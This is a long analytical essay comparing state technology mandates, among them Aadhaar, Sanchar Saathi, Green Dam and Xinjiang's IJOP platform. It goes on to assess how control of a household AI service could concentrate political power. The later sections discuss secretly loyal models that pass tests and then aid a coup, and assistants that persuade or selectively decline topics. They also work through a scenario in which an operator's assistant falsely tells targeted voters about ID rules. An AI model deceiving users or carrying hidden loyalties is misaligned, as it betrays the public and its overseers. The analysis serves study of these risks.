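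Leakage fell during those months, but economists disagree about what that means. Muralidharan and his co-authors conclude that corruption fell but legitimate beneficiaries suffered substantial harm, with 1.5 to 2 million of them losing access at some point. Jean Drèze and his co-authors reply in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the state only recovered some grain that dealers had already accumulated, and that cardholders bore 49% of the cut in supplies. They call the fingerprint checks "pain without gain", which their own survey of 890 households also found.

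Drèze and his co-authors seem to be right that the fall in leakage is little evidence of what a lasting reform would do, because it faded within about three months. The evidence for this fall is also weaker than the evidence on the checks alone, since the state introduced reconciliation everywhere at once. Muralidharan and his co-authors argue, plausibly, that reconciliation could have worked without counting the old stock, but their data are not enough to confirm it.

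The experiment covers one programme in one state in 2017, so it does not show how authentication affects bank customers or taxpayers, or that biometrics always exclude people. In an earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh, the same economists found that biometric smartcards made welfare payments faster and less corrupt. Officials there kept paying people who had no card, which probably explains much of the difference.

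An average failure rate can also obscure which households are affected. If a scanner rejects 3% of visits at random, about 31% of households will fail at least once in a year of monthly visits, and most will succeed when they return. If the same 3% comes entirely from people whose fingerprints never work, 97% of households will have no failures and the rest will never get food through the system. Old people and manual labourers have the most worn fingerprints, so the real pattern is probably closer to the second case than an official average would suggest.

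### The government's figures on savings

The government justifies Aadhaar largely by the money saved. In April 2025 it publicised an estimate by the BlueKraft Digital Foundation, an Indian research group, that direct benefit transfers had saved 3.48 trillion rupees. More than half of the estimated savings were in food subsidies, and BlueKraft attributed these savings mainly to Aadhaar-linked ration cards.

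Some of the saving is surely real, since a single number makes it harder to claim the same benefit twice. But officials also count cancelled ration cards as savings, which is risky because a cancelled card may belong to a real household. In 2017 Jharkhand cancelled between 300,000 and 1.16 million cards that had no Aadhaar link, depending on which of the state's figures one uses, and called them fake. The experiment's survey data showed that most belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer and less educated. The state had not told them. If a state cancelled 1,000 cards worth 500 rupees a month each and 300 of them were fake, its budget would show a monthly saving of 500,000 rupees, but 350,000 of that would be food withheld from families.

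### Why the app failed and Aadhaar spread

People may resist a mandate they can see but accept one that arrives in pieces. The Sanchar Saathi order threatened every phone owner at once, so newspapers, opposition parties and companies could all attack a single document. Aadhaar became necessary through many separate notifications, so a pensioner in 2017 had little reason to join a protest about the requirement for scholarships.

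The phone makers' bargaining power may explain the outcome better. Smartphones became India's largest export in 2025, and Forbes India's *Government notifies Rs62,500 crore mobile manufacturing scheme* describes ministers working with Apple to expand its production there. Apple had only 7% of Indian smartphone shipments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *India to have homegrown mobile brand by mid-2027*, so its influence must come more from its factories than from its Indian customers. The 2026 proposal for the Aadhaar app supports this explanation, because UIDAI made it privately, without a ministerial order, and it still failed after the industry objected. Publicity probably explains the speed of the December withdrawal, since the government had issued that order despite years of industry complaints.

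Campaigners also fought Aadhaar in court for about six years before the 2018 judgment. They won the interim orders and the ruling on privacy, but enrolment continued throughout. By the time the judges decided, about 1.2 billion people had Aadhaar numbers, and striking down the Act would have disrupted benefits for a large part of the country. Slow courts may therefore have done as much as the gradual rollout to make Aadhaar hard to undo.

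Aadhaar was also useful. Many poor Indians had no widely accepted identity document, and a number that worked in every state helped them open a bank account or get a phone. Many people probably enrolled as willingly as they would have applied for any other ID card. But Aadhaar's usefulness does not explain the cancelled ration cards. Those families already had a document that got them food, and the state took it away because they had not added an Aadhaar number.

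These explanations suggest that whether a state system can be blocked depends partly on who has to deliver it. The government needed a few large companies to put Sanchar Saathi on phones, and their refusal protected everyone who owned one. Aadhaar reached people through ration dealers and pension offices, which had no comparable power and little reason to resist on their customers' behalf. A ban on preinstalled state apps would not have helped the families in Jharkhand, who needed another way to collect their grain when the scanner rejected them.

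### The four questions

| | Sanchar Saathi | Aadhaar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who requires it? | The telecommunications department ordered phone makers and importers to install it, then withdrew the order | Government departments require it for particular benefits, and tax law requires it for returns |
| Who runs it? | The same department | UIDAI, a state body under the IT ministry and subject to the courts |
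| What can it see and do? | It handles phone numbers, handset numbers and fraud reports from registered users, and updates could add functions | It compares a person's fingerprints, irises or face with a central record and logs the request, and a failed match can hold up a payment or ration |
| What does refusing cost? | Nothing since the withdrawal | Extra trips and paperwork where the exceptions work, and food or income where they do not |

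## China: Green Dam and the Xinjiang policing platform

In 2009 the Chinese government ordered computer makers to supply a filtering program called Green Dam with every new PC, then backed down within three months. The order would have put the software in people's homes, although researchers found no sign that it reported to a central server. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system in the north-western region of Xinjiang, went ahead without a similar reversal. It is a central system with little equipment of its own in homes, and much of its household information comes from officials who visit in person.

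### The order to supply Green Dam

On 19 May 2009 the industry ministry, the finance ministry and a Communist Party office ordered that computers sold in China after 1 July come with Green Dam. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Notice Concerning the Computer Pre-Installation of Green Internet Filter Software* (2009) says the purpose was to protect young people from unhealthy information online. The government had bought a year's rights with central funds, so users paid nothing. OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*, a bulletin from an academic project on internet filtering, puts the price at 40 million yuan.

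Jinhui supplied the image filter. Li, Chan and colleagues report that Dazheng, a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, probably built the text filter. The CECC, a US congressional commission on China, wrote in *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009) that the Chinese government had never before made manufacturers include such software with all computers.

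The notice was unclear about what manufacturers had to do. It used a word that means "pre-installed", but on one reading they could put a disc in the box instead. They had to report how many computers they shipped with the program, though the notice set no penalty for refusing. As with the Dutch smart meters, the default would have had a considerable effect on how many households used the program. When Australia, which had more than 6 million internet subscribers, offered households a free filter, people requested only 137,000 copies.

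Some people got the program before the deadline. Schools had to install it by the end of May, and computers sold in rural areas at an average discount of 13% already came with it.

### How the filters worked

Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009), in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, examined a copy at the University of Michigan. They found three filters:

- The image filter reportedly looked for large areas of skin tone and made an exception for close-ups of faces.
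- The web filter compared addresses with lists of banned sites, some of which Jinhui seemed to have copied from an American program, CyberSitter.
- The text filter checked what people typed in various programs against lists of obscene and political phrases, including references to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. If it found one, it closed the program.

The Michigan researchers found direct evidence of political filtering when they decoded Green Dam's word lists. OpenNet Initiative researchers also saw the filtering happen when they typed the address of a Falun Gong site into Notepad, a basic text editor, and Green Dam shut Notepad down.

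The image filter was much less effective. The OpenNet researchers browsed many pornographic sites, and the only picture they saw it block was a photograph of a face in a news article. After they installed an update, the program blocked none of the results on the first page of a Google search for "sex", but it still blocked political and religious material. They thought this was probably a mistake. Even so, the government had justified the program as protection from pornography, and in their tests it was useful only for political and religious censorship.

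Users could switch the filters off. The political filter had its own tick box, but it was labelled "language processing", which would not tell a parent what it blocked. The program's errors could also be hard to understand. If someone had visited a banned news site whose address began with "e", typing that letter later could make the browser suggest the site, and Green Dam would then close every open window.

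### Security flaws and updates

The Michigan researchers found two serious security flaws in less than twelve hours. One would let any website take control of a visitor's computer. The other would let Jinhui, or an outsider impersonating it, install harmful software through an update to the lists. Jinhui released a corrected version within days, but the researchers took just over an hour to find another serious flaw in it.

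A badly written program usually endangers only the people who choose to use it. Under the Green Dam mandate, one flaw would have exposed a large share of the country's new computers, including those of families who never used the filter but had not removed it.

Green Dam also kept a local record of every site a user visited, even if the user cleared the browser's history. Judging from the program's design, an update could presumably have made it send the record elsewhere. Wolchok and colleagues found that uninstalling the program worked, but required the administrator's password and left some logs behind.

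### How the ministry backed down

Chinese users did much of the early work to expose the program. Global Voices describes activists who tested it together and published their analysis online. Teachers complained on the program's official forum that it blocked harmless sites. A Beijing lawyer challenged the policy because the ministry had not held a public hearing. A major Chinese antivirus company classified the software as malware. Others called for an internet boycott on 1 July.

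At the same time, American officials raised the matter with the Chinese government, and Human Rights Watch (2009) wrote to computer companies about it. The ministry answered that users could choose whether to load the program, according to AFP's *China to stick to controversial software rule* (2009).

Manufacturers did not resist as a group. CECC's *Chinese Government Delays Pre-Installation of Censorship Software on Computers Sold in China* says that Acer had agreed to comply and that some Lenovo computers in Beijing shops already had the program. In early June, Dell was still deciding.

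On 30 June, the day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the requirement, saying manufacturers needed more time. In August the minister, Li Yizhong, said buyers of home computers would not have to accept the program, although schools and internet cafés would keep it. Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems* attributes the delay to software bugs and widespread protests. That is plausible, but the ministry did not publish its deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced the decision.

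### How Human Rights Watch examined IJOP

The best technical evidence on IJOP comes from the phone app that officials use to send it information and receive its instructions. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 copy of the app for its 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*. Cure53, a German security company, reverse engineered the app and read its source code. The researchers recreated many of its screens, and a person who knew the app recognised them.

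They had no password and did not connect to the police servers. They could therefore see what the app asked officials to record and which alerts it could display, but not the data on any real person or how the central system chose whom to flag. They called that central system "largely a black box". The evidence for its data sources varies in strength:

| Information | How Human Rights Watch learned of it |
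| --- | --- |
| Cameras, checkpoints, visitor records from housing compounds, and devices that identify nearby phones and computers | Government purchasing documents |
| Electricity use, visits to petrol stations, and the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles | Alerts in the app |
| Parcel deliveries | The app's source code, which suggests that the central system holds these details |
| Family members, cars, bank accounts and phone software | Forms that officials fill in, some of them during home visits |

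The system links this information to each person's national identity number. In February 2018 a village work team described a Party secretary who demonstrated the system to his superior. He picked a household at random, and a technician immediately pulled up its location and information about the family.

### Officials in the home

The authorities in Xinjiang have sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit residents regularly since 2014. In October 2016 the authorities also began requiring officials to stay in the homes of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse.

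These visitors ask how a family contacts relatives abroad and whether it owns exercise equipment, and enter the answers into apps. The IJOP app does not require them to explain why they are asking or how the police will use the answers. It also treats people as suspicious if they do not socialise with neighbours and often avoid the front door. A camera could perhaps detect that someone uses the back door, but a visitor can also find this out by asking the neighbours.

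In this arrangement the official does what a household assistant with a microphone might do elsewhere. A family could be careful about what they said during a visit, but that would be much harder with a device always in the room.

### What made the system flag someone

Judging from the app, IJOP works mainly through simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, an official must find out why. The system also flags people who have been abroad "for too long" or whose phones it can no longer track. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and prompts officials to investigate the relatives of people who have obtained a new phone number.

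Leaked government documents contain similar rules. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), an internal briefing, reports that at least 4,122 people had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card.

Officials could also visit a home because of its electricity use. The app displays an alert with the meter reading and the dates of the "unusual" consumption. The official then picks an explanation from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation, farming, and tools with "no reasonable domestic use". A resident who cannot explain the reading counts as suspicious, and the official decides whether the police should investigate further.

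This check needs only a household's total electricity use, unlike software that tries to recognise a kettle or a television. It would work with an old meter if someone entered the readings. The app does not contain the threshold for "unusual" use, so it is unclear how many families such alerts affected.

Crude rules can still flag a large share of a population. Suppose ten rules each flag 1% of households at random every month. About 70% of households would get at least one alert within a year, even if none had done anything wrong.

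Senior officials chose what to do with the people on IJOP's lists, so human judgement seems to have remained important. Some experts describe a more sophisticated system. James Mulvenon, an American specialist in Chinese government documents, told the ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists, that IJOP was a "cybernetic brain" that replaced human judgement with artificial intelligence. The app offers little evidence of this, although more advanced analysis could take place on the central servers.

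### What followed a flag

The leaked *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, 2017) reports that the platform produced the names of 24,412 suspicious people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
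| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for in these totals | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" meant the camps. Excluding the people officials could not detain, about 87% were detained. At most 419 people could have been cleared, and the bulletin does not record that anyone was. The prefecture figures contain some errors, but the regional totals match those that the ICIJ and other news organisations reported.

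Under the bulletin, officials were to treat the missing people as greater risks, enter households, question people thoroughly and feed the results back into the platform. They also had to add information about anyone they considered unreliable, so that the system could watch for that person. An official's suspicion during a visit could therefore trigger a later alert, which another official might take as independent evidence.

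Alim, a former resident, said he had spent several weeks in a police detention centre. A week after his release, he set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, and the police told him to avoid public places. When he asked whether he should just stay at home, an officer said, "Yes, that's better than this, right?" Nobody had told him about the restriction or how to challenge it.

Another former resident, Aylin, said an official had accused her mother of lying about how long she had used her phone number. Frightened, her mother bought a new SIM card using her son's identity card, and two days later the authorities detained them both. This fits the app's rules on phones not registered in the user's own name, but Human Rights Watch could not trace the case through the central system.

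### The Chinese government's account

The government says it acted against terrorism, separatism and extremism. Riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. In a March 2019 paper, the government said the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

When journalists asked about the leaked documents in 2019, the government called them "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said there were no detention camps, only vocational centres that guaranteed trainees' personal freedom. It also said Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident.

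The documents are probably genuine. Mulvenon said they matched every classified Chinese template he had seen, and they fit the testimony of former detainees and the separate evidence from the app. A leaked manual for the camps orders staff to double-lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes, which is hard to reconcile with trainees having personal freedom.

Even if there were no attacks, as the official account says, that would not show that the platform had identified terrorists, because a government that detains enough people may catch some who are dangerous along with a great many who are not. By the bulletin's count, officials in four prefectures sent more people to camps in one week than the government says it arrested as terrorists across the region in about five years. Most of the behaviour the app treats as suspicious was also legal. Using WhatsApp was not a crime under Chinese law,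 and the law set no limit on how long people could stay abroad.

### IJOP compared with other systems

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares IJOP with five other government or police systems, from conception to current use. It assesses centralisation by how far executive authorities control a system and how many data sources it connects. The two most centralised systems were IJOP and Sfera, a facial-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro that police have used to detain protesters.

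They argue that such systems suit authoritarian rule because few institutions can veto or restrict them. They contrast these systems with the network run by Flock Safety, an American company that supplies number-plate cameras to police, businesses and residents' associations. No single ministry controls that network, but nobody is clearly responsible for its misuse, and it is difficult to dismantle.

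Only one of the six, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, had been formally shut down. The city ended the welfare fraud detection program after audits for bias, and officials could cite test results showing that it performed worse than the existing method. IJOP also began as a pilot, but the authorities have not disclosed its results.

The comparison is useful for this institutional contrast, but it does not independently confirm how IJOP works, because it relies partly on Human Rights Watch's research. It covers only six systems, which the researchers chose partly because public information about them was available in English.

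There is little evidence on how much of IJOP still operates. Sania and colleagues write that it is still expanding, but their sources for this date from 2020 and 2024. There is no public report that the government has closed it. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) argues that China's recent AI rules place duties on companies but do not restrict state power. That makes it plausible that the police could keep using such a platform, but it does not establish what IJOP does today.

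### Why the government dropped one and imposed the other

Green Dam affected anyone in China who bought a computer, including lawyers, journalists and urban professionals. IJOP seems to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang, and many of its rules do not mention ethnicity or religion. But the detention campaign targeted Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, who are a small minority nationally, and Han Chinese elsewhere had little personal reason to object.

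Anyone, including the people affected, could also download Green Dam, test it and publish the results, and several groups did so within weeks. The bulletins on IJOP were secret, and Human Rights Watch published its study of the IJOP app two years after the week in which officials sent 15,683 people to camps.

People in Xinjiang had almost no safe way to use what Hirschman calls voice, meaning complaint or protest. Courts were not independent, and the authorities held people in camps for far less than a public protest. Even the officials who ran the system had reason to fear it, because the app scored their work and, during the campaign, the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal.

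Computer makers had more room to refuse than anyone involved in IJOP, which a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor supplied and the police managed. The computer makers were private companies, some of them foreign, and the Green Dam notice set no penalty. But several complied, so their bargaining power explains less here than phone makers' did in India.

All these circumstances are documented, but the claim that they caused the different outcomes is an inference. Another possible cause is that Green Dam was less important to the government, which already filtered the internet through its national network. IJOP was part of a security campaign that China's top leaders supported. China had also become more repressive between 2009 and 2017.

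The ICIJ, citing Human Rights Watch, reports that police in Xinjiang required some Uyghurs to install spyware on their phones. This was more intrusive than Green Dam, yet the police could impose it on people who had little chance of refusing. This suggests that the population mattered more than the kind of technology.

### The four questions

The industry ministry and its partners placed the legal duty for Green Dam on computer makers. Xinjiang's regional authorities imposed IJOP on residents, in many respects without a clear basis in Chinese law.

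Jinhui maintained Green Dam and depended on a government contract. The police run IJOP and answer to the Communist Party, with no independent court or regulator to restrain them.

Green Dam could read what people typed, record the sites they visited and close their programs. Updates could change what it blocked. IJOP can combine a family's electricity use, movements, phone records and relationships with what officials see in the home. It can also send police to question or detain people.

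A user could have refused Green Dam by uninstalling it, if they knew the password and understood what the program did. Residents of Xinjiang had no recognised way to refuse IJOP, and trying to avoid it could set off an alert. Many of the people it flagged spent months or years in a camp as a result.

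## How control of a shared AI service could concentrate political power

In Xinjiang, the government already controlled the police and the courts when it built its data platform, so the platform extended the government's existing power. A household AI service might also give someone political power they did not have before, though this is harder to establish. It might do so in five main ways, each of which depends on assumptions that could be wrong.

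### Knowing what households say

A ruling party that could search household conversations would know what voters complain about, which of its own officials are wavering and who is organising against it. This would give it an advantage only if the operator kept the conversations and the party's rivals could not search them too.

Schneier's *AI and Spying* distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they meet, from spying, which captures what they say. Because AI removes the need for human listeners, spying could become as cheap as surveillance already is. An official could search a month of conversations for everyone who planned to attend a protest, or work out whom a suspect confides in.

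Schneier is predicting what governments will do, and he notes that home speakers listen all the time but do not yet save conversations. Not saving them is a design decision that an operator could reverse in an update.

Such searches would also wrongly flag many people. Suppose 200 people in a city of a million are organising a protest, and the software finds all of them but also flags one in every thousand other residents. The list would have about 1,200 names, and five in six of those people would have no part in organising the protest. A fair court could do little with such a list, but a government that only wanted to frighten people might not mind the errors.

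People who suspect that someone is listening may stop discussing politics at home. The operator then learns less, but people also find it harder to form an opposition movement.

### Influencing what people think

Control of the assistant's answers matters politically if people ask it about politics, the answers change what they think or do, and the change lasts long enough to matter. There is good evidence on the last two conditions, although none of it comes from a household service.

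*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

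| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of them returned and still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

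AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Saying 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so an assistant that only speaks might persuade no better than a good human debater. One with a screen could keep the advantage.

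The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation in spring would probably have little effect on an autumn election. But an assistant at home could return to the subject every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repetition sustains the effect or whether the conversations changed votes. Their participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, and nobody told them whether the stranger was a machine. People might trust a familiar assistant more than a stranger, or they might learn to discount a government's assistant as they discount its television channel.

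Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making inaccurate claims, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. An operator could also persuade people without lying. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot changed people's minds even though 95.7% of its claims passed an accuracy check. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect, which gives a dishonest operator a reason not to disclose this.

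Household records may add less to persuasion than one would expect. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), one study found that AI messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects from personalisation. The records would probably be more useful for deciding whom to approach than what to tell them.

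### Cutting people off

An operator can punish someone by withdrawing the service if that person needs it, has no quick alternative, and can be singled out. The first two conditions hold when people have no practical choice but to use the service, and the third holds when the assistant can identify its user.

Suppose Ana speaks against the housing authority at a public meeting. The next month the assistant fails to recognise her father's voice, and his pension stops. The pension office says it was a technical fault, which may be true. If the assistant checks the voices of 100,000 pensioners each month and one check in fifty fails by accident, twenty deliberate failures would be very hard to find among the 2,000 accidental ones.

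Unlike an arrest, a failed voice check gives campaigners nothing definite to protest about. But a punishment that looks like a fault deters fewer people, because Ana's neighbours may not realise she was punished. To frighten them, the authorities would have to let the reason get out, which would make it harder to deny. Ana might censor herself anyway if she knew the operator could punish her this way. Pettit calls having this kind of power over someone domination.

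### Reaching every home with one update

A government that wants to slant forty local newspapers has to persuade or replace forty editors. If one set of instructions governs the assistant in every home, and a few people can edit it without outsiders seeing, the government has to persuade or replace only those few. This makes the other kinds of misuse easier. An operator can also target them more precisely by sending a different version to one region or household.

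Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that when institutions share a model, its failures can become correlated instead of isolated. A false answer sent to every home would likewise appear everywhere at once, and somebody would probably recognise it. Anyone planning misuse would be less likely to be caught if they deceived only a small group, but they would also achieve less.

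### Needing fewer officials who might refuse

Rulers depend on officials who can disobey them, and this limits what rulers can do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. AI weakens this check if it can do the officials' work, the rulers control it, and the remaining officials cannot block it.

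A household service would mostly replace clerks, which is less dramatic than replacing soldiers, but clerks also have discretion. In Andhra Pradesh, officials kept paying people who had no biometric card. If an assistant decided claims itself, no clerk would be there to make such an exception. However, ration dealers in Jharkhand used their discretion partly to steal grain.

The service could also replace some of the people who watch residents, such as the officials who visit homes in Xinjiang. But a government would still need police to detain anyone.

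### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best statistical evidence that AI helps a government keep control comes from street surveillance in Chinese cities. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly 3 million government procurement contracts, and identifies 28,023 contracts between public security bodies and companies that make facial recognition.

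They first tested whether unrest leads local authorities to buy facial recognition. Purchases rose substantially in the quarter after an episode of unrest, but only slightly just before it. To check that something else, such as economic growth, was not driving both, they also looked at unrest predicted by the weather, since some weather makes unrest more likely for reasons unrelated to police budgets. Purchases rose similarly after that unrest.

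Beraja and colleagues found that when the weather favoured unrest, less of it occurred in places that had already accumulated more public security AI. They used the weather because places that expect unrest buy more of this technology, so simply comparing levels of unrest would mislead. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Police forces that bought more facial recognition also hired fewer new staff afterwards and shifted towards desk jobs, which fits the argument that AI reduces the number of officials a government needs.

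The companies benefited too. Two years after its first contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. A government that buys AI for political control may therefore help develop the next generation of the technology.

The evidence that the technology suppresses unrest is good but not conclusive. Places did not get the technology at random, and those that bought it also bought more high-resolution cameras, so the result may reflect the combined effect of several policing measures. Beraja and colleagues say that China's stability is not primarily due to AI.

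The study covers cameras that identify people who have already gone outside. It shows that local authorities facing unrest will pay for these cameras, and that the cameras probably help them. A home assistant could act earlier, by revealing or discouraging people's plans, but the study did not measure this.

### Coups with very few people

Plotters have traditionally needed many others to cooperate. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

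- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone.
- The people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties. A military robot might pass every security test and then, once deployed, take part in a coup.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than any human at planning, persuasion, cyber attacks or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

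Secret loyalties are the most relevant of these to a household service. A developer could train a model to favour a politician only in particular circumstances, such as the last week of a campaign, and ordinary tests might never reproduce those circumstances. The loyalty could also spread if developers used that model to help build its successors.

The first danger applies in part, because an assistant could replace the clerks who process benefits but not the army. The third mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable systems at any time. A shared public service does tasks like booking clinic visits, not designing weapons, and the plotters would want exclusive access to a more capable system than the public's.

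A household service therefore seems more useful to an elected leader who is gradually removing the limits on his power than to a general who wants to seize the capital overnight. It can help the leader win elections and discourage opponents for years, but it cannot supply the armed force the general needs.

### Gradual loss of influence

Citizens could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so cannot neglect them completely.

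If AI did most of the work, governments would need their citizens less. This situation has been compared to that of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. People's loss of influence in one area would then worsen their losses in others, because companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence politics. Elections might continue while ministers relied on AI to determine which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant.

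Some of this argument applies well to a household service. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may one day need AI in order to take part in important areas of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts. A resident who can reach the pension office only through an assistant would depend on AI in the same way.

The argument about taxes and labour applies to AI across the whole economy. A state that put an assistant in every home could still depend on taxing its citizens' wages, and those citizens could still strike.

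*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this type for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while human power declines. The criticism is somewhat persuasive, because a country whose institutions were failing might struggle to keep building data centres. It applies less to a household service, which could do harm with the AI that already exists.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing tasks to AI does not by itself disempower people who can still make the important decisions, replace the system, and rely on institutions able to change the arrangement. By that standard, South Korea's planned assistant does not disempower anyone at present, because residents can choose another one or go to an office. Ana is closer to losing all three of these abilities, because the housing authority, the clinic and the bank each made a decision that she cannot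 reverse.

### Who might misuse the service

Four kinds of people could misuse the service, and each would start with different advantages.

| Who | What they start with | What they still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rulers | Authority over the operator, its budget and often the law | Staff who comply, and courts that do not intervene |
| Insiders at the operator | Access to the records, instructions or updates | A way past their colleagues' checks |
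| A private or foreign supplier | Control of the model before the operator receives it | An operator that fails to find what the supplier has changed |
| Intruders | No lawful access | A way in, and time before anyone notices |

Rulers may be able to use a shared AI service to gain power without breaking any law. A government that can demand recordings, or approve a model's values as Russia plans to, can do a great deal openly. Insiders would usually have to act in secret, whether for money, for a party or for a minister who gives the order without writing it down.

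A supplier's influence can be hard to see even when everyone has equal access to its model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. If an assistant explained one side's pension policy fluently and declined to discuss the other's, users might take the refusal for ordinary caution. A foreign supplier may also have to obey its own government.

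Intruders could steal the AI service's records or change its answers. A foreign intelligence service might do either, and could gain just by letting people discover the attack, because voters would then doubt the correct answers too.

A safeguard against misuse by one group can make misuse by another easier. For example, a minister's power to inspect and overrule the operator at any time makes it harder for dishonest employees to misuse the service, but a dishonest minister could abuse that power.

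### A wrong answer before an election

Suppose a region has 400,000 voters, and the governing party expects to lose there by 4,000 votes on Sunday. On Thursday, a small team at the operator changes the assistant so that it falsely tells people who ask how to vote that they must bring proof of address issued this year. Of the 60,000 people who hear this, 6,000 give up on voting.

The change costs 6,000 votes, but what matters is whose votes they are.

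| Who hears the false answer | Votes the opposition loses | Votes the governing party loses | Net gain for the governing party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 people who divide evenly | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 60,000 people in districts where 70% support the opposition | 4,200 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| 60,000 people chosen from household records, 95% of them opposition supporters | 5,700 | 300 | 5,400 |

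Only the last version, in which the governing party wins by 1,400 votes, changes the result. The team needs both the update channel and the household records, so an operator that kept no political information about its users would be much less useful to the team.

Very few people would have to cooperate. Someone would have to edit the instructions, and a colleague might have to approve the edit. Someone would also have to select the households from the records, and someone would probably hold back complaints until Monday. They would not need the electoral commission, a printer or a broadcaster. If one employee held several of these permissions, two people might be enough.

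Many more people could notice something wrong. A poll worker may wonder why voters keep offering her electricity bills. A mother and son in the same flat may receive different answers, and party volunteers may hear about the rule while canvassing. An engineer may find an unexplained regional setting. But a journalist who tests the assistant from the capital would get the correct answer, and so might an inspector using a test account.

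If one in 500 of the people deceived recognises the error and tells someone outside the operator, there will be 120 reports in three days, probably enough for a newspaper story if they reach the same newsroom. If the team deceived only 5,000 people, it could expect ten reports, but the two parties would lose at most 500 votes, so this kind of fraud is most dangerous in very close contests.

The team could avoid false statements and have the assistant give opposition supporters a long, accurate account of their candidate's failures. This would be harder to expose because there would be no mistake to report, but the result would be much less certain, since each voter would have to hold a long conversation and then act on it.

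### States are often divided and incompetent

These concerns may overestimate how capable governments are. Ministries compete with each other, leak information and buy software that does not work. Russian officials produced two very different drafts on assistants within two months, and the Alice assistant inside a state-backed messenger told people to use its rivals. India withdrew an order five days after issuing it.

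This objection is strong against any plan that needs several ministries to cooperate for years, such as a subtle campaign to change public opinion. It is weaker against the election fraud, which a few capable people could carry out inside a clumsy organisation. It hardly applies to cutting people off. Jharkhand cut off many people's rations without meaning to, so a government needs little competence to do something similar on purpose.

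A government that already controls television and the police may gain little from controlling a household AI service. The service would probably matter most where rulers have to win elections and cannot fabricate the results.

### Courts and elections still bind

Dutch senators stopped compulsory smart meters, and American judges treated the collection of meter readings as a search. Where judges are independent and governments lose elections, officials have to expect that somebody will eventually investigate them. That should deter much misuse, especially by people who could lose their careers.

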